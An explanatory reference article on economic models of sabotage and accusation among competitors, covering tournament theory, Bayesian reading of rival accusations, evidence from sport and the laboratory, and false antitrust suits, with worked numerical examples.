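# Economic models of sabotage and accusation among competing rivals

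## What an accusation from a rival can tell an outsider

Economic models of sabotage and accusation describe competitors who can gain by damaging one another, in settings such as office promotions, patent races, elections and sport. A competitor can obstruct a rival, as when an employee withholds information from a colleague who wants the same promotion, or can tell an authority or the public that the rival has broken the rules. A cheat's rival often learns of the cheating before any authority does, and so may be the best-placed witness, but may also be the least impartial one, because the rival gains when the authority punishes the cheat.

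This problem has a long history in antitrust law. In the United States a firm can sue a competitor for three times the damage it suffered from an antitrust violation, and between 1970 and 1995 private suits outnumbered government suits by nine to one. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2008), in *Private v. public antitrust enforcement*, point out that firms are well placed to detect violations because they see their own industry's practices every day, while a government agency has to watch every industry. But firms also sue to gain advantages they could not win by competing for customers. Their example is Utah Pie, a small Salt Lake City producer that sued three much larger national companies when they tried to enter its market with frozen pies. The Supreme Court ruled for Utah Pie, and McAfee and colleagues doubt that competition alone would have kept the newcomers out.

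In June 2003 an anonymous caller told the U.S. Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) that BALCO, a Californian company, was supplying athletes with a steroid that no test could detect. According to USADA, the caller, apparently a prominent track coach, named athletes and then sent a used syringe. A laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the syringe contained a new designer steroid that normal testing would have missed. By late September, according to USADA's timeline, the laboratory had reported five athletes positive for it.

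The coach was Trevor Graham. *I Sparked USA Drug Probe* (Arab News, 2004) reported that at the 2004 Olympics, minutes after his own sprinter had won the 100 metres, he admitted sending the syringe. By then two of his former athletes, Marion Jones and Tim Montgomery, were under investigation or facing bans. Graham said he had been "just a coach doing the right thing", but *Coach Trevor Graham gets lifetime ban* (Pells, 2008) noted that he never explained why he sent the syringe or how he got it. USADA banned Graham himself for life in 2008, after charging him with possessing, trafficking and administering banned drugs (USADA, 2008). A court had already convicted him of lying to federal investigators. His tip was accurate even though he was a badly compromised witness.

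### Contests, sabotage and accusations

A contest, or tournament, is a competition in which prizes depend on how the participants perform relative to each other. The difference between what the winner and the loser receive is the prize spread. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the field, defines a contestant's expected payoff as the loser's prize, plus the probability of winning times the prize spread, minus the cost of whatever the contestant does to win. A contestant can raise the probability of winning by performing better or by making a rival perform worse.

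Sabotage is a costly act that lowers a rival's performance or chance of winning. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) argued that firms may narrow pay gaps to discourage it. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey, Dye (1984) and Lazear were the first economists to allow for sabotage in contests. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from punishment and spite by its motive, which is material gain. This distinction is easy to blur because a powerful contestant can bend a rule to make an attack on a rival look like enforcement.

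An accusation is a report to an authority or the public that a rival has broken a rule, whether or not the rival did. If the accuser gives something up to make it, and does so in order to win, the accusation meets the definition of sabotage even when every word is true. Unlike a jockey who bumps another horse, though, an accuser may harm a rival and also tell outsiders, such as the authority, something they did not know. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that when politicians expose each other's lies, the exposure is an attack, but it also helps voters choose better and gives candidates less reason to lie in the first place.

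The accuser also needs an audience, usually an authority that decides whether to test or investigate a competitor. *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2003) calls this authority the controller. Catching a cheat is worth 1 to the controller, and a test costs it k, which is between 0 and 1. Testing is therefore worthwhile only when the controller puts the probability of guilt above k, which gives it a reason to care how good an accusation is.

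### When a report counts as evidence

A rival's accusation is informative if the rival is more likely to make it when the violation happened than when it did not. This is the ordinary notion of relevant evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* contrasts a suspect's fingerprints in the room where a theft took place with the fact that the suspect's favourite colour is blue. Innocent people like blue about as often as thieves do, so the preference is no evidence of theft. Likewise, an accusation from a firm that accuses all its competitors is no evidence of a violation, because the firm would have made it either way.

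Bayes' rule turns the definition into a number. Let π be the probability of guilt before anyone says anything, g the probability that the rival accuses when the competitor is guilty, and i the probability that it accuses when the competitor is innocent. After an accusation, the probability of guilt is

πg / (πg + (1 − π)i).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 competitors have broken the rules, so the prior probability of guilt is 10%. If rivals accuse 90% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent, they make 90 true accusations and 540 false ones. A controller who hears an accusation should then put the probability of guilt at 90/630, or about 14%. If rivals instead accuse only 5% of the innocent, the number of false accusations falls to 45 and the probability rises to about 67%. If a test costs the controller 0.3, an accusation justifies testing in the second case but not in the first.

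The ratio of g to i rose from 1.5 in the first case to 18 in the second. Legal scholars have used this likelihood ratio as a measure of relevance since work by Richard Lempert in 1977, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. The rivals exposed 90% of guilty competitors in both cases, so an outsider needs to know both how often a rival would accuse a guilty competitor and how often it would accuse an innocent one. A rival that reports only 20% of violations but accuses just 1% of innocent competitors misses most misconduct, yet its accusation is strong evidence, raising a 10% prior probability of guilt to about 69%.

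A sincere accusation can also be uninformative. Large American AI companies have been warning of AI risks while cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, erode their commercial advantage. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that many of these views are "very genuinely held" but that the conflict of interest is still real. Such warnings are broader than an accusation against one competitor, but the same reasoning applies. If the companies would have come to believe and say the same thing in a safer world because it suited them, an outsider learns little from the warning, even if it is honest.

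An outsider can also learn from the absence of an accusation. If rivals accuse 90% of guilty competitors and 5% of innocent ones, a competitor whom nobody has accused has only about a 1% chance of being guilty.

### When accusing pays

The rates g and i are not fixed traits of a rival. They depend on what it stands to gain and lose, and four quantities cover most of it:

- The competitive benefit, B, is what the accuser gains from the accusation itself, whether or not anyone later confirms it. McAfee and colleagues describe takeover targets that bring antitrust suits against the firm trying to buy them, because the suit buys time to put up defences.
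- The confirmation reward, R, is what the accuser gains if an investigation confirms the accusation. A runner-up might inherit the medal.
- The refutation penalty, F, is what the accuser loses if an investigation shows the accusation to be false.
- The reporting cost, c, is what any report costs the accuser, including retaliation and the exposure of its own conduct.

Let q be the accuser's own belief that the competitor is guilty, and assume for the moment that an investigation always gets the answer right. Accusing then pays if

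B + qR − (1 − q)F − c ≥ 0.

Collecting the terms in q gives q(R + F) ≥ F + c − B, so the lowest belief at which accusing pays is

q* = (F + c − B) / (R + F).

This accusation threshold is this reference's own summary device, not a result from the literature. It puts very different models on one scale. With R = 2 and F = 6, three combinations of cost and benefit describe three quite different rivals.

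| Reporting cost (c) | Competitive benefit (B) | Threshold (q*) | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | Accuses if it thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | Accuses whatever it believes |
| 6 | 3 | 1.125 | Stays silent even when it is certain |

Suppose a rival sees suspicious signs in 90% of guilty cases and 5% of innocent ones. Signs raise its belief that a competitor is guilty from 10% to 67%, and their absence lowers it to about 1%. With a threshold of 0.5, the rival accuses when it sees signs and only then, so the controller ends up knowing as much as the rival does. With a threshold of 0, it accuses all 1,000 competitors, 100 of whom are guilty, and with a threshold above 1, it accuses nobody. In both cases the controller's belief stays at 10%. Constant accusation and constant silence are equally uninformative because the rival's behaviour does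 not vary with what it knows.

The threshold falls to zero or below only when B is at least F + c, that is, when the benefit of merely having accused covers the penalty for being wrong and the cost of reporting. A large confirmation reward makes a rival accuse on thinner suspicion, but it cannot bring the threshold to zero by itself, because a rival certain of its competitor's innocence expects no reward. The threshold rises above 1 only when c exceeds R + B. A heavier refutation penalty cannot raise it that far, because a rival certain of guilt does not expect to pay the penalty. A wider prize spread tends to raise both B and R, since there is more to gain from a competitor's fall, and so rivals accuse on weaker grounds.

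Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds the sender to nothing. With F and c both at zero and any positive B, the threshold is negative and the rival always complains. McAfee and colleagues treat a firm's free complaints to the government as cheap talk for this reason. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a message cannot be informative if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) rejects both the view that cheap talk generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Some overlap between what the sender and receiver want can be enough to make cheap talk informative.

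Graham's telephone call came close to cheap talk, because an anonymous caller risks little by being wrong. For the rival in the first row of the table, cutting the refutation penalty from 6 to 0 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to −1. The call alone should therefore have changed USADA's beliefs only a little, whatever Graham's motive was. The syringe deserved more weight because a laboratory could check it without trusting him.

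One reason real accusations are weaker evidence than the table suggests is that the controller may not know the accuser's payoffs. Suppose four in five rivals have a threshold of 0.5, the fifth is an opportunist with a threshold of 0, and the controller cannot tell them apart. Rivals then make accusations in 92% of guilty cases and 24% of innocent ones, and the probability of guilt after an accusation drops from 67% to about 30%.

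Investigations also make mistakes. If B is 5 and c is 1, with R and F as before, a rival needs a 25% chance of confirmation to make suing worthwhile. If a court convicts 30% of the innocent, even a rival that is certain of its competitor's innocence will sue, because its chance of "confirmation" is 30%. McAfee and colleagues reach the same result in their own model, in which firms sue only over real violations when courts are accurate, but also sue competitors who have merely become more efficient when courts are less accurate.

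### Mixed strategies and separating equilibria

The threshold takes the accuser's surroundings as given. In a full model, the competitors and the controller all respond to one another, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

Sometimes no outcome is stable if each side always takes the same action. The standard example is the inspection game, in which competitors choose whether to cheat and a controller chooses whether to pay for a test. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) explain the problem using doping: athletes want to dope without detection, and the testing body wants to catch dopers without wasting tests on clean athletes. Nobody would cheat if the controller always tested, which would make the tests pointless, but everyone would cheat if it never tested. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player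 chooses among actions with set probabilities.

Berentsen and colleagues mention fare dodging as a familiar example. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a ticket costs 3, the fine is 60, and inspecting one passenger costs the operator 6, with the fine going to the operator. If the operator inspects 5% of passengers, dodging costs 3 on average, the same as a ticket, so passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging. If 10% of passengers dodge, an inspection brings in 6 on average, which just covers its cost, so the operator is indifferent about inspecting. At those two rates, neither side has a reason to change its behavior. The passengers' payoffs therefore determine the inspection rate and the operator's payoffs determine the dodging rate, which leads to some surprising results about penalties. Passengers don't have to choose at random, because the 10% can be the share of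 passengers who dodge.

A separating equilibrium is a stable outcome in which players with different information send different messages, so each message reveals what its sender knows. In the doping game of Berentsen and colleagues, for example, losers who doped accuse the winner and losers who stayed clean do not. In a pooling equilibrium, everyone sends the same message, so the controller learns nothing from it. A rival with a threshold of 0.5 separates because it accuses when it has seen signs and otherwise keeps quiet. Rivals that always accuse or never accuse pool.

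Informed parties may also tell the truth only some of the time. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) models two senders who want opposite decisions from the same receiver. In the paper's main equilibrium, both report truthfully when the facts lie outside a certain range, and inside that range each randomizes between the truth and a misreport. The receiver can learn a good deal from the two senders but cannot take either one's report at face value.

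## How competition for a prize leads to sabotage, and who is attacked

The accusation threshold depends heavily on B, the benefit a rival gets from a competitor's trouble. Models of sabotage explain where that benefit comes from and which competitor's trouble benefits a rival most. Most of these models build on an earlier model of office promotion that did not include sabotage.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills don't. They proposed that the president's salary is a prize, and that the hope of winning it motivates people throughout their years in junior posts. The salary can therefore be worth paying even if the president does nothing to earn it after the promotion.

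In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers each produce an output equal to their own effort plus luck. The firm pays a prize W₁ to the one who produces more and a smaller prize W₂ to the other, whatever the margin. This scheme suits jobs where it is easier to see who is ahead than to measure what each person contributed. Lazear and Rosen observe that salesmen, whose output is easy to count, typically earn piece rates (a fixed sum per unit of output), while executives compete for promotion.

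More effort makes winning more likely, and winning is worth the prize spread, W₁ − W₂. A worker therefore keeps adding effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

(W₁ − W₂) × g = marginal cost of effort,

where g is the amount by which one more unit of effort raises the probability of winning. Two identical workers choose the same effort, so each wins half the time and luck alone decides between them. If luck plays a large part in output, g is small and the firm needs a larger spread to get the same effort. Raising both prizes by the same amount changes nothing except the workers' willingness to enter the contest. Lazear and Rosen showed that when workers don't mind risk, competition between firms leads to a spread at which the last unit of effort costs exactly what its output is worth. That is also what piece rates achieve, so in this model a firm has no reason to hold the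 spread below that level.

Lazear's 1989 paper supplied a reason by giving each worker a second way to win. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate his model with output as

own effort − the rival's sabotage + luck.

A worker wins by finishing ahead, and one unit taken off the rival's output moves the gap between them exactly as far as one unit added to the worker's own. The same g therefore applies to both activities, and the worker has two conditions to satisfy:

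(W₁ − W₂) × g = marginal cost of effort

(W₁ − W₂) × g = marginal cost of sabotage.

The spread is on the left side of both equations, so a larger spread raises both effort and sabotage. If the workers are identical, their sabotage cancels out and each still wins half the time, even though they have destroyed some of each other's output. Neither has reason to stop alone, because that worker would then lose more often.

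Lazear used this to argue that when a firm rewards workers by comparing them with one another, narrowing the spread of pay weakens their motive to sabotage each other. His main result is that some compression of pay is efficient within the group being compared. Personnel managers often recommend fairly equal pay for a different reason, which is that it keeps the peace among workers. Lazear pointed out that better workers might well resent equal pay, so it is far from obvious that it improves morale.

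### How far to narrow the spread

A worked example shows how much compression this argument can justify. It is an illustration with convenient cost functions, not an estimate for any real firm. Let effort e cost a worker e²/2 and sabotage z cost θz²/2, so that a higher θ makes sabotage more expensive. Write x for the spread multiplied by g. The marginal cost of effort is e and the marginal cost of sabotage is θz, so the two conditions give

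e = x and z = x/θ.

Each worker's expected output is then x − x/θ. Subtracting the costs of effort and sabotage leaves a surplus per worker of

x(1 − 1/θ) − (x²/2)(1 + 1/θ),

which is highest at x = (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

| Cost of sabotage (θ) | Best x | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
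| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When θ is 4, the best spread, x, is 0.6, compared with 1 when sabotage is impossible. When θ falls to 1, sabotage is as easy as work and each unit of effort comes with a unit of damage. The best spread is then zero, so the firm would do better not to hold a contest. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Drago and Turnbull (1991) drew that conclusion for workplaces where sabotage is a serious threat.

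Compression lowers output in this example. A firm that ignored sabotage and kept x at 1 with θ at 4 would get an output of 0.75 per worker instead of 0.45, but its surplus would be lower (0.125 instead of 0.225). The workers would put so much more into effort and sabotage, and the firm must compensate them for both in wages if it wants them to stay. Output rises after compression only if sabotage falls by more than effort does. In *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview*, Amegashie (2013) makes the same caveat about Lazear's result and suggests that compression is most likely to be worthwhile in organisations already plagued by destructive behaviour.

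The example may also overstate the benefits of large prizes, because effort in it grows with the prize indefinitely. In Amegashie's 2012 two-stage model, increasing the prize raises only productive effort until the prize reaches a certain value. Beyond that value, productive effort stays flat and only sabotage increases. In one case of Chen's 2003 model, sabotage does not depend on the spread, but Chowdhury and Gürtler note that this case requires very restrictive assumptions about production and costs.

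Workers also differ in how willing they are to sabotage. Lazear called the aggressive ones hawks and the cooperative ones doves, and suggested that firms consider the difference when deciding who works with whom. A firm could give each type its own workplace, with a narrow spread for the hawks and a wider one for the doves, but it would have to identify the types itself. Workers have no incentive to sort themselves this way, because hawks would rather compete with doves than with each other. In the example, suppose a hawk with θ equal to 1 competes with a dove whose θ is 4, and x is 0.6. Both put in an effort of 0.6, but the hawk destroys 0.6 of the dove's output while the dove destroys only 0.15 of the hawk's. The hawk's expected output is 0.45 and the dove's is zero, so the hawk usually wins without working any harder.

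Hawks should therefore collect at the top of any organisation that promotes winners. For this reason, according to Amegashie, Lazear thought it might be better to pay senior managers for their own results than for outdoing one another. He also recommended keeping competitors physically apart. His example was AT&T, the American telephone company, which usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries before its break-up. Contenders who worked together at head office seemed to sabotage each other more.

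Tachibanaki and Takeuchi looked for such pay compression in a survey of 1,861 white-collar employees at five large Japanese firms, each in a different industry. They classified the employees as hawks or doves from their answers to six questions about work and promotion. Among employees in their thirties, firms with more hawks had less varied wages (a correlation of −0.51), as Lazear's argument implies, but among those in their forties, firms with more hawks had more varied wages (+0.71). They conclude that large Japanese firms compress pay for younger workers to limit sabotage, but the evidence is weak because it covers only five firms and the correlation changes sign with age. Pay compression also has other explanations. Akerlof and Yellen argued in 1990 that workers regard compressed pay as fair and work harder for it, and Frank argued in 1985 that people will accept less money to be at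 the top of their firm's pay scale.

### Whether larger prizes bring more sabotage

Saboteurs hide what they do, so economists have tested the effect of the prize spread mostly in laboratories, where they can see every choice. In an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), which Amegashie describes, groups of four participants competed for a prize by choosing how much productive effort and how much sabotage to pay for. The experimenters fixed the prizes in one version, while in the other a fifth participant, acting as employer, set them before the four chose simultaneously. Both effort and sabotage rose with the winner's prize. Several later experiments also found more sabotage at wider spreads, including Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, in which participants did a real task.

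The participants responded to more than money. They sabotaged more when a person playing the employer set the prizes than when the experimenters did, and according to Chowdhury and Gürtler this happened when the employer set them low. In another experiment that Harbring and Irlenbusch published in 2011, sabotage fell when the instructions described an employer and employees and used the word "sabotage" for lowering another participant's output. It also fell when the employer and workers could talk, because they agreed on small prize spreads in exchange for high output. So most people seem to have some moral reluctance to sabotage others, and an abstract laboratory game removes part of that reluctance. I would trust such experiments more on the direction of the effect than on its size.

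Sabotage does not seem to require a monetary prize. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid participants a fixed wage and told some of them how they ranked. Performance improved, but when participants could pay to spoil each other's work, some did, even though a higher rank earned them nothing. Paying winners and losers the same may therefore not eliminate sabotage if people can see who is ahead.

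Economists could test for sabotage outside the laboratory when football leagues began to award three points for a win instead of two. A draw still earned one point, so a winning goal now gained a level team two points instead of one. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied the change in Spain. They compared teams' behaviour in the league with their behaviour in another competition whose incentives had not changed, which helps to rule out a general shift in how the teams played. They found that teams attacked more but also played substantially more destructively, with no net change in scoring.

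Chowdhury and Gürtler also report that teams started with more attackers, more defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. Teams that were ahead became more conservative, which makes sense because conceding an equaliser now lost them two points instead of one. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010) compared the 1994–95 and 1995–96 seasons and found that winning teams became more likely to have a player sent off. Counting an extra defender as sabotage is debatable, since defending is part of the game. The rise in fouls and dismissals is better evidence because these involve play that referees penalise.

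A 2009 rule change in judo tested the other side of Lazear's condition, the cost of sabotage. Judges penalise fighters for moves that only hinder an opponent's attack, but the new rule let each fighter commit one such offence without penalty. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) treated the change as a natural experiment and compared the World Championships before and after it. According to Amegashie, they found a considerable increase in these moves across 1,422 fights. In a survey of 115 people at a judo Grand Prix, more of this behaviour reduced spectators' enjoyment.

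There is very little evidence from outside sport. Drago and Garvey (1998) surveyed Australian employees and found that they helped their colleagues less when the gains from promotion were high. This fits Lazear's argument, but withholding help is at most a mild form of sabotage, and the survey does not show that workers actively damage each other's work.

### Why the strongest contestants attract the most sabotage

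With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a target. Shubik noticed in 1954 that in a truel, a duel between three people, the best shot may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two both aim at the best shot first.

Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, worked out the equivalent for contests. A contestant has to beat everyone to win, so a gain against one rival helps only if the contestant also beats all the others. Suppose a contestant has independent chances of 40% of beating a strong rival and 80% of beating a weak one, and sabotage could raise either chance by one percentage point. The extra point against the strong rival helps in the 80% of cases in which the contestant also beats the weak one, so it adds 0.8 points to the chance of winning the prize. The extra point against the weak rival helps in only 40% of cases and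 adds 0.4 points, so attacking the strong rival is twice as productive.

Everyone else makes the same calculation, so the strongest contestant attracts the most sabotage and the chances of winning move closer together. They become equal under two further assumptions: each unit of sabotage destroys a fixed amount of output, and its cost depends only on the total a contestant commits. Anyone who attacks all rivals can then move a little sabotage from a weaker rival to a stronger one at no extra cost, and gains by doing so until all rivals are equally strong. Each of n contestants then wins with probability 1/n, however different their abilities. In one of Münster's examples, three contestants can have the same chance of winning even when one has costs up to two and a half times those of the other two.

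In Münster's model, the contestants' chances of winning are no longer equal when one is far better than the rest. The others then direct all their sabotage at her, but she remains the favourite. Attacks by other contestants narrow a leader's advantage but do not reverse it.

Sabotage can prevent a firm from using a contest to identify its best worker, and can even discourage that worker from entering. When everyone wins equally often and the cost of effort rises with its square, a worker who is twice as efficient puts in twice as much effort and bears twice the total cost, but rivals destroy enough of the extra output to leave the worker's chance of winning unchanged. The ablest worker therefore gains the least from the contest and may not enter, in which case the firm promotes someone less able. This result depends on the cost function, and able workers still do better than the others if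 costs rise even more steeply than an exponential curve. The firm could pay everyone to take part, but it would then overpay the weaker contestants. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) addresses the same problem, observing that winner-take-all contests may even out everyone's chances of winning and make the best contestant hard to identify.

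Chen (2003) reached a similar conclusion with a different model. In his model, each extra attack on a contestant does less damage than the last, and contestants differ in their skill at sabotage as well as at work. According to Münster, contestants who are good at working relative to sabotaging then attract the most attacks, and the contestant with the highest expected output may not be among them. If everyone is equally good at sabotage, both models predict that the same contestants suffer most. If their skill at sabotage differs, a skilled saboteur may win the promotion ahead of a better worker.

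Laboratory evidence supports the general pattern. In an experiment by Harbring, Irlenbusch, Kräkel and Selten (2007), high-ability participants sabotaged each other more than they sabotaged low-ability ones. Chowdhury and Gürtler also cite a study of bowerbirds. Male bowerbirds build decorated nests to attract females, and they wreck the nests of other males. They did more damage to nests that a researcher had decorated with an unusually large number of berries.

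Two-person contests need another explanation, because there is only one possible target. Deutscher, Frick, Gürtler and Prinz (2013) proposed that weaker contestants gain less from productive effort than abler ones do, so they rely more on sabotage. Matches in German professional football fitted this prediction, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler. Tests using football have to account for the weaker side usually having less of the ball and making more tackles, some of which become fouls. Judo avoids this problem, and Balafoutas and colleagues found the same pattern there, with lower-ranked fighters using more obstructive moves and higher-ranked opponents facing more of them.

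### Early leads and other exceptions

In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, Gürtler and Münster (2009) studied contests with several rounds. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, they found that players hold back in the early rounds because leading would make them targets later. In a later model, Gürtler and Münster assumed that sabotage also hurts its victims psychologically. Contestants may then help their rivals early on, or even sabotage themselves. Neither result applies if someone can build a lead that nobody can catch, because sabotage in the last round would then be pointless.

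Ishida (2006), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, compares this to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because a good result today brings a harder performance target tomorrow. In a tournament, a good result brings more sabotage. Ishida's 2012 version offers a fast track for promising workers and late selection as ways to avoid the problem, both familiar from large firms.

In three-person contests run by Gürtler and colleagues (2013), participants who led at the start of the final round attracted more sabotage. Expecting this, participants put in less effort in the earlier round. When the experimenters concealed the interim scores, nobody knew whom to attack and early effort recovered. Carpenter and colleagues found a similar loss of effort when contestants could underreport each other's work. Concealment is less practical outside the laboratory, since a firm can hardly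 promote people in secret and a sports league cannot hide its standings.

In some contests, the leader is not the main victim. Amegashie and Runkel (2007) modelled a four-player knockout in which players could interfere with the semi-final they were not playing in. The most able player has the most to gain from reaching the final, and so cares most about whom he would meet there. In one equilibrium he is the only saboteur, and he helps the weaker player in the other semi-final, so his victim is still the stronger of his two possible opponents in the final.

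In other cases, contestants attack the weakest. In Gürtler and Münster's model, players sometimes attack weak rivals in early rounds to eliminate them from the contest. Gürtler (2008) found that a team may do best to attack the other team's weakest member if each player's contribution has diminishing returns and depends on what team-mates contribute. The prize structure can matter as much as the format. In Yumoto's (2003) contest, everyone except the last-placed contestant receives a prize, so contestants sabotage the least able to make sure somebody finishes below them.

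Münster's model also includes contestants who are easier to damage, such as new employees who depend on colleagues for information. In the model, they suffer more sabotage than otherwise similar rivals and win less often. Münster connects this to research on workplace bullying, which describes some victims as unusually conscientious and high-achieving and others as unassertive. Both fit his model, since people may attack a colleague who is a threat or one who is easy to hurt.

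Horse racing shows that sabotage depends on how close a contest is, as well as on how the contestants rank. Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 British races from 2010. In handicap races, the better horses carry extra weight to make the race fairer, which evens the field and reduces the favourite's chance of winning. Interference, such as bumping another horse or blocking its path, was substantially more likely in these races than in the others. A more even field puts more rivals within reach, where a small obstruction can change the result. Closely matched horses probably also run closer together, so some of the extra contact may be accidental. According to Amegashie, there were 2,564 alleged cases of interference that year, and about a third of them (847) led to a guilty verdict.

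### Why more rivals can mean less sabotage

A contestant who works harder gains on every rival, while one who sabotages a rival gains only on that rival, as do all the other contestants. Konrad (2000) called this the dispersion effect. The saboteur makes all the effort but shares the benefit with the victim's other rivals, so each would prefer someone else to do it.

In Münster's equations, the incentive to sabotage falls quickly as the number of contestants grows. When all n contestants have the same chance of winning, a unit of sabotage against one rival raises the saboteur's chance by only 1/(n − 1) as much as a unit of effort would. In the illustration where θ is 4, a contestant commits one unit of sabotage for every four units of effort when there are two contestants, one for every sixteen when there are five, and one for every forty when there are eleven. This weakens Lazear's case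 for compressed pay. The best value of x rises from 0.6 with two contestants to about 0.92 with five, close to 1, its best value when sabotage is impossible.

Chen (2005) pointed out that a firm can get some of this effect by considering outside candidates for a promotion, because employees can outperform an outsider by working harder but cannot sabotage one.

There is little evidence on how the number of rivals affects sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) varied the size of their laboratory tournaments and found no effect on sabotage, but this was not a clear test of Konrad's prediction. Each act of sabotage in their experiment reduced every opponent's output, so a saboteur gained on everyone, just as a harder worker would, and had no reason to leave sabotage to others. The experiment suggests that the dispersion effect should not protect anyone from attacks that harm all rivals at once.

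Culprits may be harder to identify in contests with many competitors, which makes sabotage harder to deter. Harbring and colleagues (2007) found less sabotage when participants could see who had committed it, and Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the threat of retaliation deters saboteurs. Vandegrift and Yavas found that participants chose sabotage less often when they faced the same opponent repeatedly than when they faced new ones. Retaliation can also escalate. In experiments by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014), where victims could strike back and attackers could respond, players sometimes ended up doing nothing but damaging each other.

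### When the attack is an accusation

If rivals use accusations as sabotage, they are likely to accuse the competitors they would gain most from harming. The number of accusations against a competitor will then depend on its rank as well as its guilt.

Equally guilty groups can face very different rates of accusation. If damaging a leader is worth 7 to a rival and damaging a mid-ranked competitor is worth 3, with the other payoffs and the suspicious signs unchanged from the earlier example, the accusation threshold is 0 for leaders and 0.5 for mid-ranked competitors. If there are 1,000 of each, with 100 guilty in both groups, rivals accuse all 1,000 leaders but only 135 of the mid-ranked competitors. Because rivals accuse every leader, guilty or not, only the accusations against mid-ranked competitors are evidence of guilt. Someone who counted accusations would wrongly conclude that leaders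 break the rules about seven times as often.

An outsider could correct for this by comparing the number of accusations against a competitor with the number that others of the same rank usually face. The correction is imperfect because cheating can put a competitor in the lead, so a high rank can be partly a sign of guilt. A jump in accusations just after a competitor moves up is also ambiguous. Rivals may be attacking because of the rise, or they may be reporting the cheating that produced it.

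Having more challengers also makes each one less willing to accuse the leader. Suppose the leader's fall is worth 7 to a single challenger, but ten equally placed challengers would share that gain, so each can expect only 0.7. With the other quantities unchanged, the threshold for accusing rises from 0 to about 79%. A single challenger would accuse the leader whatever it believed, while each of the ten would need stronger evidence than the suspicious signs, which raise its belief only to 67%.

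## When rivals accuse or mark each other down falsely

Most sabotage requires access to the victim. An employee can withhold information only from a colleague who needs it, and a jockey can block only a nearby horse. But a false report needs only an audience that will act on it, so a rival who has never been near the victim's work can send one with little effort. Keeping competitors physically apart, as Lazear advises, therefore doesn't protect against false reports.

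Competitors who grade each other's work can hurt a rival with an undeserved low mark instead of a formal charge. The mark is usually safer for the person giving it, because it is an opinion that nobody can prove false. Economists have modelled formal charges, mainly lawsuits and paid tips, in more detail, but much of the evidence comes from marks.

### Suing a competitor that broke no law

In McAfee and colleagues' model of antitrust enforcement, two firms share a market, and the first gets a chance to do something that would take profits of T from the second. The action may be an improvement that benefits consumers or a violation that harms them, and the first firm knows which before deciding whether to go ahead. If it does, the second firm also learns which it was, but the government gets only a signal that is right more often than wrong. The second firm complains to the government whether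 or not there was a violation. The government then decides whether to sue, and if it does not, the second firm can sue on its own.

The court reaches the right verdict with probability r, which is more than one half. If it finds the first firm guilty, it orders the firm to undo the action and pay T in damages. The second firm therefore expects to recover rT by suing over a violation and (1 − r)T by suing over a legal action. It will bring a false suit whenever (1 − r)T exceeds its own legal costs. The suit has no competitive benefit apart from the verdict and carries no refutation penalty, so the accusation threshold depends only on the award and the cost of suing.

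In an invented example, T is 100 and suing costs the second firm 15. If the court is right 90% of the time, a false suit brings in 10 on average and is not worth filing. If the court is right 80% of the time, it brings in 20, and the second firm sues even though it knows its competitor did nothing wrong. The first firm's behavior then depends on the cost of defending a suit.

| Court accuracy (r) | Cost of defending a suit | When the second firm sues | What the first firm does |
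|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Only over violations | Acts only when the action is legal |
| 80% | 30 | Always | Acts only when the action is legal |
| 80% | 85 | Always | Never acts, even legally |
| 60% | 30 | Always | Acts whether or not it is legal |

In the first row, the first firm knows that the second would sue over a violation but not over an improvement, so the first never breaks the law and the second never has to sue.

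With 80% accuracy and a defence cost of 30, the first firm still obeys the law because breaking it would lose money, but the second firm sues every time. Every suit and every guilty verdict in that market is false. Someone who looked only at the court records would see one suit in five succeed and might conclude that violations were fairly common. If a defence costs 85, the first firm also gives up its improvements, because after a suit it would keep an average of only 80 of the 100, less than the defence costs.

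The government does not sue in any of the four rows. It knows less than the second firm and can rely on that firm to sue over every violation, so it saves its own legal costs. The government sues only when a lawsuit would cost the second firm too much even over a real violation. The outcome can then resemble the inspection game, with the government suing some of the time and the first firm breaking the law some of the time.

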